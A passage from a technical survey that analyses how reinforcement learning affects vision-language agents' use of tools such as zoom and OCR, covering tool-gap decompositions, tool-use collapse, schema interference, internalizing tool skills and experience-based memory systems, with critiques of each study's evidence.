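The three models' final scores with tools were within 1.5 points of each other. Before RL, the last model scored 20 points lower with tools than without them. This gap narrowed during RL, which accounts for 76% of the model's improvement, but tools still lowered its final score. Most of what the model learned about tools was to avoid them, and its tool use fell from 51% of questions to 5%.

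### Four ways a tool can change an answer

A tool gap of zero could mean that the tool changes nothing, or that it corrects as many answers as it spoils. Ma and colleagues therefore sort the questions by whether the model was right without tools and whether it called the tool when it could. Their four categories are:

- Call gain: the answer was wrong without tools and becomes right after a call.
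- Schema gain: the answer was wrong without tools and becomes right with the tool available, though the model doesn't call it.
- Call harm: the answer was right without tools and becomes wrong after a call.
- Schema harm: the answer was right without tools and becomes wrong with the tool available, though the model doesn't call it.

The "schema" is the description of the tool in the prompt, which gives its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs.

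Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right without tools. These invented counts show what happens when the tool becomes available.

| | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 wrong without tools | 50 questions, 15 become right | 30 questions, 3 become right |
| 120 right without tools | 60 questions, 9 become wrong | 60 questions, 3 become wrong |

The model now gets 120 + 15 + 3 − 9 − 3 = 126 questions right. Subtracting the original 120 and dividing by 200 gives the gap in percentage points:

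tool gap = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm = 7.5 + 1.5 − 4.5 − 1.5 = 3

The same steps work for any set of counts, so this is an accounting identity and needs no assumption about how tools work.

Each part is also the product of three shares, which Ma and colleagues call mass, policy and quality. In the example, the model fails 40% of the questions without tools (mass), calls the tool on 62.5% of those failures (policy), and gets the answer right after 30% of those calls (quality). This gives a call gain of 7.5%.

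Measuring these parts separately keeps a drop in call gain from being misread as worse tool use. Suppose training cuts the failures without tools from 80 to 48, but the model still calls the tool on the same share of them and corrects the same share of those it calls it on. It then calls the tool on 30 failures and corrects nine, so its call gain drops from 7.5 points to 4.5.

The categories partly mix the effects of tools with instability in the model's answers. Thyme's answers often changed with the prompt even when it made no call, and such changes would count as schema gain or schema harm. Some answers that change after a call might also have changed without one. If RL makes a model's answers more stable, all four parts can shrink even if the model has learned nothing about tools. Running the tool-free test twice with differently worded prompts would show how much of each part to expect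 from instability alone.

### Less harm, but few new corrections

Harm fell steadily in both models, mainly through lower schema harm in Qwen2.5-VL and lower call harm in Qwen3-VL. Call gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but declined throughout training in Qwen3-VL. The table shows how often a call changed the result.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, wrong answers corrected after a call | 10% | 13% |
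| Qwen2.5-VL, right answers spoiled after a call | 40% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL, wrong answers corrected after a call | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL, right answers spoiled after a call | 16% | 7% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it. The drop from 40% to 4% is by far the largest change in the table, and it supports the claim of safe coexistence. One possible cause of such harm is misplaced trust in a tool's output. In *ToolGate*, for example, the agent gave up 43 correct answers after the tool returned a false result. That count is uncertain because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases about whether the tool's output was correct or could be checked at all.

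The evidence that the models failed to master the tool is less clear, partly because they had fewer failures left to correct as training went on. Without tools, Qwen3-VL failed 47% of questions at the start and 31% at the end. If it had called the tool on every failure and corrected 41% of them, its call gain would have been about 19 points at the start and 13 at the end. At the actual final correction rate of 37%, the gain at the end would have been about 11 points. Most of the drop in the maximum gain, from 19 points to 11, comes from the smaller number of failures.

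The remaining failures are also likely to be harder, since the model has already learned to solve the easier ones. To account for this, Ma and colleagues measured the correction rate on two other sets of questions. The rate increased substantially on questions that each model had failed without tools before training, but little on questions that the model had failed without tools both before training and at the checkpoint being tested.

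Neither set isolates skill with the tool. The first includes questions that the model has since learned to answer unaided, so its correction rate would rise even if the crops added nothing. The second excludes those questions, but it changes between checkpoints and gets harder as it shrinks, so a steady correction rate could reflect some improvement. A fairer test would take the questions that the final model still fails without tools and compare how often the first and last checkpoints answer them correctly with tools.

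In most of the corrections that did occur, the crop was judged helpful. Ma and colleagues collected all 269 call gains from the two final models, and two PhD students and Gemini-3-Pro judged whether the crop had helped. A case counted only if the human and AI judgments were both positive. By this standard, the crop helped in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 cases (93%) and 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 (63%). In the other 30 Qwen2.5-VL cases, the answer became right but the judges did not agree that the crop was useful, as would be expected if some of the model's call gain is instability. Gemini saw the correct answer while judging, so it may have overrated crops that merely looked relevant.

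### Training without the tool, or with a bonus for using it

RL can change how a model handles a tool even if the model never uses the tool in training. As a control, Ma and colleagues trained both models without the tool, then made it available during testing. They also tried a third version, which kept the tool in training and added 0.1 to the reward for each attempt in which the model called it and answered correctly.

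Qwen2.5-VL trained without the tool almost stopped calling it, so its call gain and call harm both fell close to zero. Ordinary training with the tool preserved some call gain while reducing call harm. The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't, which increased both call gain and call harm. Its success rate on the questions it couldn't already answer improved only modestly.

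For Qwen3-VL, all three kinds of training produced similar curves. Its call harm fell even when it trained without the tool, so RL on the questions alone seems to have been enough to reduce it. Practice with the tool appears to matter more for Qwen2.5-VL, which had not learned to crop before. The results are therefore weak evidence that RL in general teaches models how to avoid harmful calls.

### When the prompt describes a tool that the model can't run

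Ma and colleagues also tested the untrained models with the tool described in the prompt but its use forbidden. Average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. They call this schema interference. The table includes two individual benchmarks, with scores in percent.

| | No tool | Described but forbidden | Tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, average | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
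| Qwen2.5-VL, V\* | 78.0 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VisualProbe easy | 39.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, average | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, V\* | 82.7 | 57.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, VisualProbe easy | 41.8 | 27.0 | 56.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL's performance dropped almost as much when the tool was forbidden as when the tool was usable. The initial drop therefore seems to come mostly from the changed prompt and little from bad crops. Qwen3-VL's performance dropped more when the tool was forbidden but improved when it was usable, probably because the model had learned to rely on cropping, which the ban prevented.

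When Qwen3-VL could use the tool, its schema gain and schema harm were both about one point, so the 13-point loss doesn't measure the harm the description does in normal use. Ma and colleagues therefore reject the forbidden-tool score as a baseline. With that baseline, the tool would seem to add 21.2 points to Qwen3-VL instead of 8.2, because much of the apparent benefit would come from lifting an artificial restriction.

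Similar losses occur in text models. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang and colleagues imposed a tool-calling format without providing any tools. This lowered Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.6 points but lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's by 12.8.

A tool can also stop a model from answering questions it could answer without one. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models simple factual questions while offering a related but unnecessary tool, such as a weather lookup alongside a question about the layers of the atmosphere. Across the six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two models were barely affected. A one-sentence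 instruction about the tool's scope raised some models' scores by up to 45.6 points.

The size of the effect may therefore depend on the exact prompt, and Ma and colleagues used only one description of their tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the language model Phi-4 called a tool on 45%, 92% or 77% of graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it received. Moving the description into the system prompt made Qwen3-8B call a tool on every problem about molecules. A different description of Ma and colleagues' tool could change both the starting gap and the four parts in MED.

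### Results with other tools

MED's findings cover one tool and two models of similar size from the same family, trained with a frozen vision encoder and rewarded only for correct answers. Training the encoder might further improve accuracy without tools, or might help the models read their crops. Ma and colleagues also warn that more complex tools could behave differently.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual Tool Use*, applied MED's four-part split to an agent with three other tools. One reads text, one extracts data from charts, and one locates objects and crops them. Their method, AOVO, has the model continue from the same partial reasoning with and without a tool's output. It then trains mainly on questions where the output makes the result better or worse.

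On OCRBench, the agent's tool gap rose from −2.8 points after fine-tuning to +4.4 after RL. Call harm fell, as in MED, but call gain also rose. Ordinary GRPO brought the gap only to +0.6, so the choice of training questions seems to have mattered. The tools may have mattered too, because a dedicated text reader can recognize words that Qwen2.5-VL would misread even in a good crop. On MathVision, where a better view of the picture is less likely to solve the problem, the gap stayed near zero.

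RL training also had to include questions where using tools hurts performance. When the researchers removed these questions, the agent called tools 83% of the time instead of 45%, and its gap on OCRBench fell to −3.5 points.

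## Training the same model with and without tools

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement from RL also appeared when the models worked without tools. The tools may still have contributed, because an agent that zooms in on thousands of signs during training might learn where signs usually hang and how blurred lettering tends to look. That knowledge would stay in its weights after the tool is removed.

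In a typical case, *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* reproduced the training of DeepEyes with its zoom tool available throughout, and the model's V\* score without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. A single training run can't show whether the zoomed-in crops taught the model something or whether RL on the same questions would have raised the score as much without them.

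Matched training runs can. The researcher trains two copies of a model on the same questions with the same reward, gives tools to only one of them, and then tests both without tools. If the copy that trained with tools scores higher, the tools served as a training aid. (Ma and colleagues also trained a control without the tool, but they used it to study tool calls.)

### Agents that stop using their tools

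Kim and colleagues used questions about 3D space, such as which of two objects a man in a photograph is facing, to compare copies of a model trained with and without tools. They started from Mini-o3, which had already learned to zoom, and gave it further RL on 1,200 questions. They tested the copies on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions, and averaged the results of eight attempts at each question.

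With ordinary RL, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%, while the share of attempts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to 2%. Kim and colleagues call this tool-use collapse. It happened even though they used a version of GRPO with less bias toward short attempts and didn't penalize attempts that ran out of turns. Shao and colleagues' model also stopped calling tools when it received real crops, and they suggest this was because answering directly earned about the same reward in fewer steps.

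When Kim and colleagues banned tools throughout training and testing, accuracy reached only 58.1%, which suggests that the agent needed the tool early on. They describe the early tool use as scaffolding, meaning that zooming exposed the model to evidence and lines of reasoning that continued to help after it stopped zooming.

The few remaining tool calls are unlikely to explain the 1.1-point difference. If the agent called tools on 2% of test attempts, the calls would have had to correct a wrong answer more than half the time. The ban itself is a more plausible explanation, because Mini-o3 already zoomed routinely and the banned copy had about 100 updates to adapt. Both copies also kept whatever Mini-o3 had gained from tools in earlier training, so the experiment tests only the effect of having tools in the last stage.

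| Training | Accuracy (%) | Final tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.2 | 2 |
| Tools banned | 58.1 | 0 |
| Bonus for correct answers with tools | 59.9 | 100 |
| Diversity term | 62.9 | 3 |
| Diversity term, tools banned | 57.8 | 0 |

A bonus for using tools raised tool use to 100% but accuracy to only 59.9%. Kim and colleagues think this is because the agent kept looking at the same places. Across 50 sampled attempts at each training question, the average overlap between crops was about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, with or without the bonus. In one picture, the crops clustered around a man's upper body, although the question also depended on a stroller elsewhere in the scene.

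Their remedy adds an entropy term to the training objective. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. When entropy drops below a target, the term pushes it back up, so the model tries more varied reasoning and crops. The average overlap fell to 0.49 and accuracy reached 62.9%, though tool use still faded. Applying the term for only the first 60 updates gave 62.5% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from early exploration.

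With tools banned, the same term didn't help. The resulting gap of 5.1 points is better evidence for scaffolding than the original 1.1 points. If only about 3% of test attempts included a tool call, those calls can't explain a gap that large. Both scores come from the checkpoint that scored best on 3DSRBench itself, so they are probably slightly inflated.

Kim and colleagues also trained a different agent, with tools for reading text and detecting objects, on questions about medical images. It scored 46.3% with ordinary RL, 47.2% with the tool bonus and 48.8% with the diversity term. These percentages imply a test of about 450 questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about 11 correct answers. Kim and colleagues report no run with tools banned on this test, so the results provide little evidence about scaffolding.

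### Variation between training runs

Kim and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Two RL runs of the same recipe will end with different scores, because the order of the questions and the model's sampled attempts vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with only the random seed changed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual sampling error.

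Other studies of vision-language models give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points on tests of locating items on a screen. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), two ordinary GRPO runs finished 1.6 points apart on a geometry test but only 0.2 apart on an average of other benchmarks. Three runs in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), which used the same RL algorithm as Kim and colleagues, differed by 0.6 points on an average of 14 benchmarks.

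A 1.1-point difference on one benchmark could therefore easily be due to chance. A 5.1-point difference is much less likely to be, although it still comes from only one run of each kind.

A similar comparison by Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, suggests that the effect isn't general. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL once without tools and three times with a zoom tool, using a different extra reward each time. They then tested all four copies without tools on V\*, both versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld. The copy trained without tools averaged 72.6%, and the three trained with the zoom tool averaged between 73.4% and 73.7%, again about one point higher.

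Helm and Gurevych got the opposite result when they repeated the experiment with InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Every copy trained with tools did worse without them than the copy trained without tools. Even for Qwen2.5-VL, the advantage of training with tools disappears on their synthetic test, which uses grids of muffins and chihuahuas because the two look alike from a distance. When asked to find the only muffin in a grid, the copy trained without tools scored 63.8%, while the three trained with tools scored between 54.3% and 60.6% without them.

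### Four pairs of runs

Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use tools, then continued training with GRPO on the same data, either with tools or without. They ran each version four times to account for variation between runs. The runs with tools improved faster and peaked at an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the runs without tools. The scores with tools then declined while those without tools kept improving, and the gap between the two groups shrank from its peak of 0.064 to 0.036.

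Cui and colleagues infer that the model had learned part of what the tools contributed. The shrinking gap is weak evidence for this, because a fall in the score with tools would also narrow it. The peak of 0.76 doesn't show that the benefit lasts without tools, since the agent presumably still had them. If the gap at that point was between 0.036 and 0.064, the agent would have scored about 0.70 to 0.72 without tools, no better than the runs that never had them.

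They therefore looked at individual questions, starting with those the model got wrong unaided but right when given a tool's output. Training should be able to reproduce some of these gains, but not those that depend on details the model never receives. To separate the two, they used the "encoder-view probe", which runs the tool on the reduced image the model receives, enlarged again. If the output still corrects the answer, the tool contributed only a computation, such as reading a word; otherwise, it relied on detail lost when the image was reduced.

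They then measured the internalization rate, the share of these questions that the copy trained with tools solves unaided and the copy trained without tools does not. The rate peaked at about 0.19 near step 163 and later fell to 0.14 for questions where the tool supplied a computation, but stayed near 0.02 for questions where it supplied lost detail. The rate rose sharply once the relevant part of the image was about the size of one encoder patch, the small square that the encoder processes as a unit. Raising the input resolution also brought the rate for lost-detail questions almost up to the rate for computation questions.

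This pattern fits the theory well, but the 0.19 probably overstates how much the tools taught the model. The rate counts only questions on which the copy trained with tools does better. If that copy alone solves 19 questions in every hundred and the other copy alone solves 15, the net benefit is four questions. Cui and colleagues treat 0.02 as the noise level, but both copies will nearly always fail when the necessary detail is missing, so they will rarely differ by chance. The rate between two of their runs without tools would be a better measure of noise.

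### Training a model to predict its tools' output

Ordinary RL with tools gives a model no direct reason to learn what its tools do. Cui and colleagues' method, Tool-to-Self, makes this an explicit goal. It uses the same three kinds of specialist tool as AOVO, for reading text, reading charts and locating objects. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers collect questions that the model gets wrong alone but right with a tool's output. They use the probe to keep those where the model's input contains enough information, raising the resolution where that helps and discarding the rest.
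2. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, turns these examples into demonstrations. Fine-tuning on them teaches the model to call the tools and also to predict what they will return.
3. During RL, the chance that a requested tool actually runs falls steadily from 100% to zero over the first 500 of 600 updates. When the tool doesn't run, the model has to write its own prediction of the output and continue from that.
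4. The tool still runs out of the model's sight. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for a prediction that resembles the real output.
5. A copy of the model that can see the real output acts as a teacher. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, provided that the teacher answers correctly.

The last step is called on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the teacher evaluates text the model has written and can therefore correct the mistakes the model makes.

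The table shows average scores without tools, in percent, on 11 benchmarks grouped into perception, reasoning and general understanding. The internalization rates cover the questions where the tool supplied a computation.

| Training | Average score | Internalization rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO without tools | 70.8 | – |
| Tool-to-Self | 74.3 | 0.42 |
| No output prediction in fine-tuning | 71.5 | 0.18 |
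| No prediction reward or teacher in RL | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| All tools withdrawn at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 |
| Penalty for tool calls instead of withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 |
| Distillation from the same tools alone | 73.0 | – |

Practice at predicting tool output seems to matter most, since leaving it out of fine-tuning removes 2.8 of the 3.5 points gained over ordinary GRPO. But Tool-to-Self also learns from specialist tools whose output the GRPO baseline does not receive during RL. Distillation from the same tools closes 2.2 points of the 3.5-point gap, leaving 1.3 points for the rest of the method. Cui and colleagues report no repeated runs for these comparisons, so the 1.3 points are uncertain.

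The largest gain on a single benchmark is also partly due to a weak baseline. Tool-to-Self scores 85.2% on V\* and ordinary GRPO 73.3%, but the original Qwen2.5-VL scores 78.5%, so GRPO made the model worse on this benchmark. Without V\*, Tool-to-Self's advantage in perception falls from 4.4 points to 2.9.

Agents that keep their tools still do better on some tests. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, Mini-o3 scores 88.2% on V\*. On OCRBench, DeepEyesV2 scores 88.2% and Tool-to-Self scores 81.2%. Lost detail could explain the difference on V\*. But Tool-to-Self is 3.6 times faster without tools than with them.

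Cui and colleagues also argue that training gave the model new abilities and didn't just elicit existing ones. They compared Pass@k for Tool-to-Self and the original Qwen2.5-VL on DocVQA (documents), MathVision (math) and MME (general), with up to 256 attempts per question. If training only made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the original model should catch up as it gets more attempts. It didn't catch up on any of the three benchmarks, and the gap widened on MathVision.

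This supports the claim of new ability, but it doesn't show that the tools were responsible. The comparison is with the original model, so it includes the effects of the larger model's demonstrations and of RL in general. Running the same test on the GRPO baseline would remove most of these differences. MME is also a poor choice because its yes-or-no questions are easy to guess within 256 attempts. Pass@k varies between training runs. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three runs of the same GRPO recipe on text-only mathematics scored 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% at Pass@256.

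### Imagining a closer look

In *Thinking Without Images*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to internalize zooming without calling a tool during training. Their model, Imagine-OPD, describes in words where it would zoom and what it would expect to see there. For example, it might write that it mentally zooms into the left riverbank and can now see a person holding a suitcase.

Its teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also receives the correct answer and real close-ups of the relevant regions. As in Tool-to-Self, training moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's. After training on 19,000 questions from V\*'s training set, Qwen3-VL-4B's average score across V\*, MME-RealWorld-Lite and both versions of HR-Bench rose from 70.4% to 76.7%. The 8B version's average rose from 72.6% to 77.1%.

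Cai and colleagues varied what the 4B model's teacher could see and also trained the model with ordinary GRPO.

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| GRPO, no teacher | 83.8 | 79.5 | 74.3 |
| Teacher sees the answer | 82.2 | 78.5 | 73.3 |
| Teacher sees close-ups | 87.4 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| Teacher sees both | 88.0 | 83.3 | 78.6 |
| Both, but the model chose the regions | 86.4 | 79.8 | 75.1 |

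On V\*, the close-ups account for nearly all of the gain. On HR-Bench, most of the gain requires both the close-ups and the answer. The close-ups also have to show the right place. Every training question came with boxes marking the relevant regions, and both HR-Bench scores fell by 3.5 points when the model proposed its own regions instead. This limits the method to data with such annotations. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers updated the teacher along with the model instead of keeping it frozen.

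The gain is probably not just the benefit of a zoom tool moved into the weights. In Wang, Peng and colleagues' tests on the two versions of HR-Bench, a zoom tool gave Qwen3-VL-4B no benefit, whereas Imagine-OPD gained 5.0 and 5.7 points on them. The annotated close-ups were probably better than those the model would have chosen itself.

The HR-Bench gains also failed to replicate. When Cui and colleagues tested the 4B version, it scored 74.6% on HR-Bench 4K and 72.6% on HR-Bench 8K, slightly below their scores for the original Qwen3-VL-4B. It scored 2.6 points higher than the original on V\*. A different prompt might explain the discrepancy, since Cai and colleagues explicitly invite the model to imagine zooming in their prompt.

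### Training only the choice of tool

In all of these experiments, training changes the model that answers the questions, so better tool use is hard to separate from better unaided reasoning. Huang, Ji and colleagues, in *Learning to Select Visual Tools from Experience*, avoid this problem by using two models. In their system, VisTA, one model uses the question and picture to choose from 23 tools, including chart readers, geometry parsers and object detectors. A second model receives the tools' output and answers the question. They train the first model with RL and keep the second frozen.

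The chooser receives a reward of 1 when the answer with its tools is correct, −0.5 when the answer is correct without the tools but wrong with them, and 0 when the answer is wrong either way. Both models start as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ChartQA-OoD uses altered charts, such as charts with the text labels removed, and Geometry3K contains geometry problems with diagrams. The scores are in percent.

| | ChartQA | ChartQA-OoD | Geometry3K | MathVerse |
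|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 76.4 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 46.7 |
| Untrained chooser | 76.1 | 66.8 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Trained chooser, one round | 79.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Trained chooser, up to three rounds | 79.9 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 52.1 |

With an untrained chooser, tools lower the score on two of the four tests. Training the chooser then adds 2.3 to 5.9 points in a single round, all of which must come from learned selection because the answering model hasn't changed. This training adds nothing without tools, because the chooser then has nothing to choose and the frozen model answers as before. The three-round scores isolate the effect of training less clearly, since the table has no untrained chooser with three rounds.

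The chooser may have learned mostly which chart tool is best overall. Always using that tool scores 78.3% on ChartQA, which could account for 2.2 points of the 3.0-point gain. Matching tools to individual questions would then add only 0.8 points. At least one of the nine chart tools leads to the right answer on 88.0% of questions, so better selection could raise the score further, though the 88.0% includes lucky answers.

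The learned selection also works with a different answering model. When Huang and colleagues replaced the frozen model with GPT-4o, the trained chooser, with no further training, scored 3.3 to 8.5 points higher than the untrained one. It also outperformed GPT-4o choosing its own tools, by 3.5 points on ChartQA and 2.3 on ChartQA-OoD. VisTA can't yet be used to study zooming in the same way, because its chooser picks a tool but can't specify which region to crop.

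## Adding accumulated experience to agents that already have tools

VisTA still required training the model that picks the tools, whereas stored knowledge requires no training. Measuring the tool-only baseline therefore takes only one more run, with the stored text left out.

Jiang and colleagues ran this baseline and a no-tool baseline for XSkill on four commercial models. Their main tests used VisualToolBench, TIR-Bench, AgentVista and MMSearch-Plus, a set of questions about pictures that require web searches.

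### From old attempts to a new prompt

XSkill learns from 100 training tasks on each benchmark, and Jiang and colleagues tested it on 109 to 214 others. On TIR-Bench, they used only five of the 13 task types, including mazes and text recognition.

The agent attempts each training task four times. A second model, the helper, then reviews the attempts, the images they produced, and the correct answer. For each task, the helper drafts a workflow and can add or revise up to four experiences of at most 64 words each. One experience from VisualToolBench concerns price charts whose dates run backwards along the axis. These charts are mirrored, so the agent should flip them before deciding which price is the latest.

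The helper merges experiences that are close in meaning and prunes the collection when it grows past 120. It also combines the workflows into one skill document of about 1,000 words.

For a new task, the helper names two or three subtasks, such as dealing with a flipped image, and XSkill retrieves three experiences for each. The helper adapts the experiences to the picture, drops any that don't apply, and shortens the skill document to about 400 words. The agent receives this as optional advice and then works with its tools for up to 20 turns.

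### Splitting XSkill's gains

The table shows Average@4 across the four benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | No tools | Tools only | Tools and knowledge | Gain from tools | Further gain from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.65 | 23.87 | 28.63 | +6.22 | +4.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 22.11 | 33.63 | 40.34 | +11.52 | +6.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.89 | 20.61 | 23.19 | +6.72 | +2.58 |
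| o4-mini | 14.95 | 19.56 | 23.72 | +4.61 | +4.16 |

With XSkill, Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 11 points higher than it does without tools, but tools alone provide more than half of that gain. The tool-only baseline matters even more for judging the three earlier memory systems that Jiang and colleagues ran on the same tasks. One of them, Agent-KB, brought Gemini-2.5-Pro to 24.99%, which is 7.3 points above the no-tool baseline but only 1.1 above the tool-only baseline. Across all four models, the earlier systems changed the tool-only average by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, so stored text often adds very little.

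The split also varies a lot between benchmarks. Each cell below shows the gain from tools, then the further gain from knowledge, in percentage points.

| Model | VisualToolBench | TIR-Bench | MMSearch-Plus | AgentVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +4.44, +5.14 | +7.01, +4.74 | +11.13, +6.40 | +2.29, +2.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +16.82, +4.56 | +3.87, +15.38 | +23.10, +4.15 | +2.29, +2.75 |
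| GPT-5-mini | +10.40, +0.23 | +3.50, +4.75 | +11.14, +1.89 | +1.83, +3.44 |
| o4-mini | +4.91, +5.37 | +4.49, +5.63 | +9.96, +1.42 | −0.92, +4.20 |

On MMSearch-Plus, tools account for 63% to 88% of the total gain, depending on the model. This makes sense because the questions depend on facts outside the picture, and a stored tip can suggest what to search for but can't replace the search.

Gemini-3-Flash shows the opposite pattern on TIR-Bench, where tools add 3.87 points and knowledge adds 15.38. The training and test tasks come from the same five kinds, and the only tool is Python, so code that solved one maze may also solve another. But the overall score doesn't show which kinds of task improved. Without TIR-Bench, the model's average gain from knowledge falls from 6.7 points to 3.8.

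Some of the other gains are tiny. GPT-5-mini's 0.23-point gain on VisualToolBench amounts to two more correct attempts out of 856. The gains on AgentVista, which has 109 test tasks, are equivalent to three to five tasks, too few to rule out chance for any one model. However, knowledge raised the score in all 16 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since the models share test tasks and three of them share the same stored knowledge, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

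### Whether the knowledge needs the tools

The results in the appendix don't include the missing fourth condition, knowledge without tools, so the interaction for Gemini-3-Flash could be anywhere from zero to 6.71 points, or more.

The skill document for VisualToolBench includes a warning that a ball in the air can look as if it has crossed a line, and advice to judge its position from its shadow. A model can follow that advice without tools, but it must be able to run code to use the document's Python functions for flipping, rotating and cropping pictures.

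Jiang and colleagues also counted how often Gemini-2.5-Pro's tool calls failed on VisualToolBench. The failure rate was 29.9% with only experiences and 15.3% with only skills. Syntax errors fell from 20.3% of calls to 11.4%, and calls to a wrongly named tool fell from 16 to two. Only an agent that runs code can benefit from fewer code errors, so this suggests a positive interaction between tool access and learned knowledge.

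The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Both agents in this comparison had stored knowledge, so 29.9% isn't the failure rate of the tool-only agent. Although one agent had half the failure rate of the other, their accuracy was similar, at 27.45% with skills and 26.64% with experiences.

Experiences had a clearer effect on the choice of tools. Adding them to the tool-only agent raised code's share of calls from 66.6% to 74.5% and lowered web search's share from 31.7% to 22.0%. Adding only skills hardly changed the mix. This shift, too, could affect the score only because the agent had tools.

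The same experiment covers all four combinations of experiences and skills, always with tools. The agent scored 25.35% with neither, 26.64% with experiences, 27.45% with skills and 30.49% with both. Experiences alone add 1.29 points and skills alone add 2.10, but together they add 5.14, which is 1.75 points more than the sum of their separate gains. Jiang and colleagues report the drop in score from removing each one, which is 3.04 points for experiences and 3.85 for skills. Those drops add up to 6.89 points, more than the whole gain, because they count the 1.75-point interaction twice. The interaction amounts to only 15 attempts out of 856, so it could easily be noise.

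### Answers, helpers and another look at the picture

Unlike the tool-only agent, XSkill benefits from the correct answers to 100 training tasks as well as from accumulated experience. The agent can't reuse these answers on the test, because the training and test tasks don't overlap, but the helper uses them to tell good attempts from bad ones. The results therefore show what an agent can learn when someone checks its practice attempts. It might learn less in everyday use, where often nobody checks its work.

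GPT-5-mini and o4-mini used what Gemini-3-Flash had learned. With tools alone, Gemini-3-Flash scores 13 to 14 points higher than they do, so their gains may partly reflect knowledge from a stronger model. The two Gemini models learned from their own attempts, which makes their gains better evidence for learning from experience, although XSkill's design allows a stronger model to act as the helper even in their case.

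Borrowed knowledge doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash's knowledge to two open models, with these results in percent.

| Model and benchmark | No tools | Tools only | Tools and borrowed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VisualToolBench | 7.94 | 11.09 | 10.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMSearch-Plus | 2.37 | 9.95 | 13.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, VisualToolBench | 10.51 | 11.80 | 11.52 |
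| Qwen3-VL-235B, MMSearch-Plus | 2.49 | 8.76 | 10.43 |

On VisualToolBench, the knowledge made both models call tools more often (from 2.7 to 4.2 calls per task for Qwen3-VL-32B) but slightly lowered their average scores. Jiang and colleagues suggest that outside advice can interfere with a weaker model's own way of using tools. Pass@4 rose slightly for both models, so the additional calls may have made their answers more varied without making them more reliable.

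The helper also processes the test picture, which gives XSkill extra chances to detect something in it. For example, to recommend rotating an upside-down image, the helper must first detect that it is upside down. Its instructions prohibit filling in answers or data from the picture, but detecting the orientation may already be a large part of the task.

When Jiang and colleagues left out the rewriting and trimming, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on VisualToolBench fell from 30.49% to 28.97%, losing 1.5 of the 5.1 points that knowledge had added. Leaving out the division into subtasks lowered the score by 1.3 points. They removed these steps one at a time, so the helper still saw the picture in both tests. Using placebo text, or giving the tool-only agent the same amount of extra computation, would be a more direct control.

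### Advice before every action

XSkill gives its advice once, at the start of a task. In *MuSEAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had their agent look for advice before every action, reasoning that the most useful advice depends on how far the agent has got.

They split each of four benchmarks in half, using one half for practice and the other for testing. The agent had 13 tools, including cropping, zooming, text recognition, object detection, depth estimation and web search. After the practice attempts, GPT-4o scored every step from 0 to 10 and wrote one or two sentences of advice about it. A high score meant that the step had helped a successful attempt or contributed to the failure of an unsuccessful one. For failed attempts, GPT-4o also saw the correct answer. Advice from steps that scored at least 5 went into the store, which therefore covered both good moves and serious mistakes.

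In one practice question, the agent had to find the colour of an umbrella. Locating the umbrella scored 9, while running text recognition on it scored 1.

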